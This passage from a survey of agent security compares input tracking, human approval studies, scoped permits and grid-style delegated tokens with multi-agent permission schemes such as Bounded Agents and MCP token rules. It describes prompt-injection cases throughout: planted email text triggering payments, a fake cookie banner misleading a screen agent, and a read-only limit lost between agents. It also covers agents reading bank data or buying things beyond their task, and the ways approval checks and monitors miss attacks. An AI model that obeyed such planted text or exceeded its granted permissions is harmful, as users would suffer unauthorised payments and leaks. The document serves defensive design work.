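Later designs try to recover some of the lost tasks. *Environment Steering* (2026) compares Data Flow Control with nine other defences on a benchmark whose tasks change as the agent works. The other defences either stopped most attacks and completed few tasks, as CaMeL did, or did the reverse. Data Flow Control completed 61% of tasks and let no attack succeed. Part of the improvement came from telling the agent which rule it had broken, so that it could try another way; a general refusal message didn't help.

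Input tracking is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. This adds 1.88 times the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, that the undefended agent uses. A version based on Fides, another tracking system, added 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens because it reruns the planning model with the full history at every step. Even with additional checks, a fake cookie banner could mislead the agent.

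Input tracking can also miss influence that leaves no exact copy. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* follows only registered sources and transformations, so it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, argues that harm can come from "influence, not content alone". For example, a payment to a familiar supplier may look normal even when a planted line of text caused it.

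### Asking a person to approve

A person who knows the purpose of a task can notice problems that no rule covers. Most of the 15 agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask the user to approve individual commands or calls. LangChain's approval feature also lets the user correct the arguments before the call runs.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and put a clearly dangerous command in one of the permission requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

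The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline fits habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a warning they see often. But even early on, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so habituation can't fully explain the approvals. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have felt they had little to lose.

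Unclear approval requests may be another reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found problems with user review in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

People did better in a study with plain-language descriptions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The study took them about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of these. The difference from Anthropic's result may come from the clearer descriptions, the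 shorter session or the more familiar actions.

Another group in Yan's study wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 97 of 245 unwanted actions, or 39.6%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved about two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Yan added participants to this group without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

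Anthropic now uses a second model to check most calls in Claude Code by default. This model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that both it and the testers saw. After improvements, it still missed 7% of attacks by an outside research company. These figures come from Anthropic and support its own product, and a model's judgement is less certain than a fixed rule about an account number. Still, they are a strong argument against relying on a person to read every request.

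Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may often have rejected a plan because they disliked the approach, not because it was unsafe, but they were evidently reading the plans. A person might therefore approve the limits of a whole task once and let software check each call against those limits. The software also has to stop the agent from changing a call after approval. In Ma and Schmid's system, approval covers the exact request, so changing the recipient invalidates the approval.

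### One invoice and five calls

Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to fetch invoice 1187 from a supplier and store it in the firm's accounts folder. Before the agent starts, trusted software fills in a permit from the request and the firm's own records, and the bookkeeper approves it:

| | Fetch | Store |
|---|---|---|
| Host | supplier.example | storage.example |
| Path | /invoices/1187.pdf | /accounts/1187.pdf |
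| Account | the firm's customer account | the firm's storage account |
| Size | up to 2 megabytes | up to 2 megabytes |
| Expiry | 15 minutes, one use | 15 minutes, one use |

The agent might then make any of these calls:

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Store the invoice in the accounts folder | allow | every value matches |
| Upload it to files.stranger.example | refuse | wrong host |
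| Follow the supplier's redirect to a machine inside the firm | refuse | the new host isn't in the permit |
| Upload it to a stranger's account at storage.example | refuse | wrong account |
| Store the payroll as /accounts/1187.pdf | allow | every value matches |

An allowlist of hosts would also have stopped the upload to the stranger's server, and a redirect check would have stopped the connection to the internal machine. The permit may be stricter about redirects than necessary. If the supplier moved its invoices to a new host, the software would refuse the redirect there too, and the bookkeeper would have to approve a new permit.

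Unlike a list of hosts, the permit can rule out uploads to the wrong account, even though both accounts are at storage.example. To enforce this, the software has to know which account an upload will reach. It can make sure by supplying the firm's login itself and refusing ready-made upload links, which may lead to someone else's account.

A permit can name an exact path only if someone knows that path in advance. If the bookkeeper knows only that the supplier keeps its invoices under /invoices/, the permit has to cover that whole folder, and the agent could fetch the wrong invoice without breaking any limit.

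The payroll passes the check because the permit doesn't describe the file's contents. It goes to the firm's own folder, so the harm depends on who else can open that folder. If the outside auditor can, the payroll has leaked through a connection that the bookkeeper approved.

Input tracking can close this gap by also requiring that the stored file be the one the agent fetched from the supplier. In Ma and Schmid's design, the agent would receive a reference such as INV_42 and a short summary, while a trusted store kept the invoice. If the permit named that reference, the software would refuse to store the payroll instead.

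That rule would still accept a false invoice if someone had broken into the supplier's server and replaced the bank details. The file would come from the right host and path and go to the right account. To catch the change, the bookkeeper would have to compare the bank details with those already in the firm's records before paying.

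## Passing limited permission to another server or agent

A program that asks a server to exchange data with a third machine can include a credential that permits only that exchange. The third machine then checks the credential instead of having to trust the server's address. Particle physicists copy files between computing centres this way. Most comparable work for AI agents is still in drafts and prototypes.

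### From GridFTP to web tokens

The experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator, generate about 50 petabytes of data a year. More than 170 sites in the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) store and process it. Most of the data moves by third-party copy, the grid's name for a third-party transfer, with a central transfer service as the client. The grid used GridFTP, a set of extensions to FTP, for over a decade, as Bockelman, Hanushevsky and colleagues explain in *Bootstrapping a New LHC Data Transfer Ecosystem*.

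GridFTP kept FTP's steps for transfers between two servers but added encryption and stronger logins to the control connection. The client commonly gave the sending server a proxy credential, a certificate that let the server act in the client's name. The sending server could use it to prove its identity on the data connection, but grid sites rarely did this, partly because one of the main server programs didn't support it. Without that proof, the two servers had no more evidence about each other than in ordinary FTP.

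A proxy credential usually expired within a few days, but until then it gave its holder the rights of the person it represented. A malicious server could have used the credential to read or delete that person's files at other sites.

The grid began to replace GridFTP because of a maintenance problem, not an attack. In 2017 the Globus team announced that it would stop supporting the Globus Toolkit, on which many GridFTP servers depended. The replacement, HTTP-TPC, uses HTTP, the web's protocol, and bearer tokens, strings of text that give access to anyone who presents them. *Third-party transfers in WLCG using HTTP* (Bockelman, Ceccanti and colleagues, 2020) reports four independent implementations by March 2020.

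### One transfer, step by step

Suppose the transfer service has to copy the file /data/run7 from site A to site B. Millar (2019), in *Third-Party Copy with HTTP*, outlines the exchange, and Bockelman and colleagues give the details:

1. The transfer service asks A for a token that permits downloading /data/run7 and nothing else. It also has a token for storing the file at B.
2. It sends B a copy request with the file's web address at A. The request contains both tokens, and a label tells B to forward A's token.
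3. B checks its own token. It then sends A an ordinary download request and copies A's token into it unchanged.
4. A checks the token and sends the file to B.
5. B reports its progress to the transfer service, which can cancel a slow transfer. At the end B reports success or failure.

The service can also send the copy request to A, which then uploads the file to B. Either way, only the server that receives the copy request needs special software, so the other can be almost any web server.

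In FTP, the PORT command contained no evidence that the client was allowed to use the other machine. Here the token provides that evidence, and A can check it because A issued it. But B still connects to whatever address the client supplies, so unless B also limits its destinations, a client could use B for server-side request forgery (SSRF) against an internal page that requires no token.

The grid's common token rules, which WLCG (2019) published, let each experiment run its own service for issuing tokens. A token has three main limits:

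- **Scope** is the permitted action and path. A token to read /foo doesn't work for /bar, and a token to create files doesn't permit overwriting or deleting them.
- **Audience** is the server or servers that should accept the token.
- **Lifetime** should be about 20 minutes and has to be under six hours. The rules keep it short because they include no way to cancel an access token early.

### Stolen tokens and dishonest servers

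Someone who steals the token for /data/run7 can download that file until the token expires. Stealing it may not take much skill, because a token is text that software can accidentally write to a log. WLCG's *Token Transition Overview* (2025) warns about this.

The transfer service gives B A's token, so if B is dishonest, it can download the file again or pass the token to someone else. It can also store altered data and report success. Comparing checksums, short values computed from a file's contents, catches accidental damage, but a dishonest server could report the correct checksum for a file it had changed. B can't use the token to delete the original at A or read other files there, as it might have done with a proxy credential.

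How much damage is possible therefore depends on how narrow the tokens are. In June 2026 the four large LHC experiments differed considerably, according to Ellis and Elmsheuser (2026), in *Introduction and News*:

| Experiment | What a read token covers | What a write token covers |
|---|---|---|
| ALICE | one file in one place | one file in one place |
| ATLAS | any file in one place | one file in one place |
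| CMS | any file in any place | one dataset at any site |
| LHCb | one file in one place | one file in one place |

A dishonest site that received a CMS read token could use it to read CMS files at other sites. CMS chose a broad audience for these tokens so that a program could switch to another site when one failed. The meeting notes *CMS Audience for storage* also record an objection that narrow tokens make failed transfers harder to debug.

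Short lifetimes also mean issuing more tokens. TNC25's *Token based authorisation* (2025) puts the grid's load at about 5 million transfers a day, each of which needs permission to read the source and write to the destination. Using a separate token for each permission would require 10 million tokens a day, or about 116 a second, and renewing tokens while files wait in a queue would add more. Litmaath's *Token Transition common aspects* (2024) reports that ATLAS has therefore used tokens that cover a single file but last several days. This exceeds the six-hour limit in the 2019 rules, but the 2025 overview accepts longer lifetimes for tokens with a narrow scope or audience.

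The grid began moving to tokens in July 2017, and the change has been slow. In September 2025, about half of ATLAS's production transfers used tokens, but only about 5% of CMS's did (Litmaath, 2025, *Progress in the WLCG Transition to Tokens*).

### An invoice request that loses its read-only limit

A transfer request may pass through several programs before the file moves. On the grid, a scientist can ask a data management system called Rucio for a copy of a file, and Rucio then asks the transfer service to make it. *WLCG Authorisation from X.509 to Tokens* (2020) explains that Rucio can use either a token issued for the scientist or one issued to its own administrator account. If Rucio uses the administrator token, later services can't apply the limits on the scientist's access, so Rucio has to apply them itself.

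AI agents can form similar chains, because one agent may split up a task and give parts of it to others. In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues describe how a limit can disappear along the way. Their example is invented, and one version of it goes like this:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading.
2. One message contains planted text that asks for a payment.
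3. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the read-only limit.
4. The finance agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential.
5. The payment service recognises the credential and makes the payment.

The payment service correctly identifies the caller but cannot detect that the request began with a stranger's email or that the user authorised only reading.

To prevent this, the first agent's software has to pass on the limit in a form that other software can check. The finance agent also has to act under the permission it receives. If it uses its own standing payment credential for every request, a read-only token from the first agent does not limit what it can do. Hardy's compiler failed in the same way when it used its own license to open a file that the user had named.

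### Permission that can only shrink

A common rule for delegation is that a program may pass on all or part of its permission but never more. Macaroons, the type of token in Millar's account of grid transfers, support this rule by letting a program add restrictions, such as a shorter lifetime or a single recipient, before passing the token on. Surapani and colleagues note that this works only if the server that checks the token understands the restrictions.

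Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a system in which software outside the model calculates the smaller permission. A permission S has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the kinds of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the first agent's permission with the limits of the second agent's role:

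S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The result allows only the resources, actions and data that both permissions allow, and keeps every prohibition from either. In the invoice example, the first agent might have permission to read the inbox and the invoices. The finance agent's role might cover invoices and the bank account, with permission to read and pay. The two permissions overlap only on reading invoices, so the finance agent can't make a payment for this task.

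The system also sets budgets for a whole session, such as a maximum number of actions that can't be undone. If the first agent uses part of a budget, the next agent gets only what is left. Muruaga proves that under these rules, the set of resources a compromised agent can affect never grows from one agent to the next. But the set can stay the same size, so the proof doesn't help much if the user's original permission was too broad.

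The list of prohibited combinations covers actions that an agent may need separately but that could cause harm together. For example, an agent that both reads confidential files and sends email could leak the files. The software records what the agents have done in the session and refuses an action that would complete a prohibited combination. A user can lift some of these prohibitions in advance by declaring a task that needs both actions, such as emailing a confidential report to an auditor. The rule then no longer controls which file the agent sends, just as an allowlist of hosts doesn't.

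Before any call runs, the software also verifies the agent's identity, ties the call to the current task, and compares it with the purpose declared at the start. High-impact actions need separate approval, and nothing runs if the audit log is unavailable.

### How *Bounded Agents* performed

Muruaga's main test assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. It used 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would follow planted instructions.

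| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data or money | 75% to 100%, depending on the type of task | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing or creating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same kind of action that the user's task required, such as creating a calendar entry. The other four succeeded because the policy didn't prohibit reading something and then deleting it.

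The system's gaps are clearer on another benchmark, InjecAgent, where it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but 60.4% of the 510 other attacks succeeded. Each of those other attacks needed only one permitted action with harmful values, and the system isn't designed to check those values. Blocking data theft also depended on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded.

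The evidence on delegation itself is more limited. Muruaga ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and the software made the expected decision in each. These scenarios test whether the software follows its own rules, not whether real groups of agents could finish their work under them.

Muruaga also measured the share of user tasks the agent completed using Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. In a direct comparison with Progent, an earlier system that checks tool calls against written policies, no attack succeeded against either system, and Progent's task completion rate was 1.6 percentage points higher. The extra mechanisms for delegation therefore brought no measurable benefit on that benchmark.

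The system blocked 23 of 24 attacks in a separate set that Muruaga designed. The other attack, which read data in one session and sent it in another, succeeded because the software doesn't keep a history across sessions.

### Tokens for one recipient

Even a token with a narrow scope can be dangerous if several servers accept it. Any server that receives it can present it to the others and pose as the client. Limiting the token's audience to one server prevents this.

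The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, if that server uses the protocol's login system. The server has to check that the token was meant for it, and MUST NOT "accept or transit any other tokens". A server that needs to call another service therefore has to obtain a separate token rather than pass on the one it received.

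Read literally, this rule would also prohibit the grid's method, in which the client deliberately gives site B a token meant for site A and B forwards it. The token's narrow scope limits what B can do with it. Under the MCP rule, B would need its own permission to use A. B would not receive the client's token, but someone would still have to make sure that B's permission covered only this client's file.

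MCP's login system is optional, and servers that run on the user's own computer should take credentials from their environment, such as the computer's settings. If a server doesn't indicate which permissions a request needs, the client should ask for every permission on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only basic permissions, but a long list would produce a token with broad permissions.

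### Standards for agent authorisation

Much of this work builds on OAuth, the usual way to let one program act for a user on another service. A basic OAuth permission might allow an agent to send email without limiting the recipient or the task. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can describe a particular transaction in more detail. Another, Token Exchange, lets a program trade one token for another that it can use with the next service, and the new token can list the programs that have acted for the user so far. But as Muruaga points out, listing those programs doesn't narrow the permission. Neither extension has software calculate a narrower permission at each step or restrict combinations of permitted actions.

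Newer proposals deal with agents directly. The draft AI Agent Authentication and Authorization treats an agent as a program with delegated authority, and recommends that systems keep information about the user and the agent for later checks. The Agent Identity Protocol proposes a chain of tokens for MCP and A2A where each step has a limited permission and evidence of where it came from.

Surapani and colleagues say that such proposals reflect an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. No widely adopted vocabulary yet describes a task's purpose in a form that servers can enforce. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already let cloud customers restrict which tools or services an agent can use, but the agent's credential doesn't identify the user's task that justifies a particular call.

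### Valid tokens used for the wrong purpose

A valid token shows that someone granted a permission, but not that they wanted this particular use of it. The grid has the same problem with human users. *Results from the Token Usage Risk Assessment* (Doidge, 2026) describes how a working group on token security scored 11 threats from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The two it considered most likely, at 4, both involved deliberate or accidental misuse of ordinary users' legitimate tokens. Stolen or leaked tokens for data access scored 2 for likelihood, though their impact could be greater.

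Narrower tokens reduce this risk, but they're harder to create for many agents than for the grid. In a grid transfer, the file and both servers are known before the transfer starts, whereas an agent may first have to search for the right file.

A token can also remain valid after its task is done. If an agent has a 20-minute token and reads an invoice in two minutes, planted text could lead it to use the token again in the remaining 18. A single-use token would prevent that, but the agent would need a new one whenever a download failed.

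An agent can also use each permission properly and still do something the user never agreed to. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant with permission to use someone's calendar, location, email and contacts. By combining this data, the assistant might infer a relationship that no single source reveals, even though every token was valid and every request stayed within its limits.

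Writers in both fields suggest asking a person again before the most serious actions. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Doidge suggests that mass deletions on the grid might require two people.
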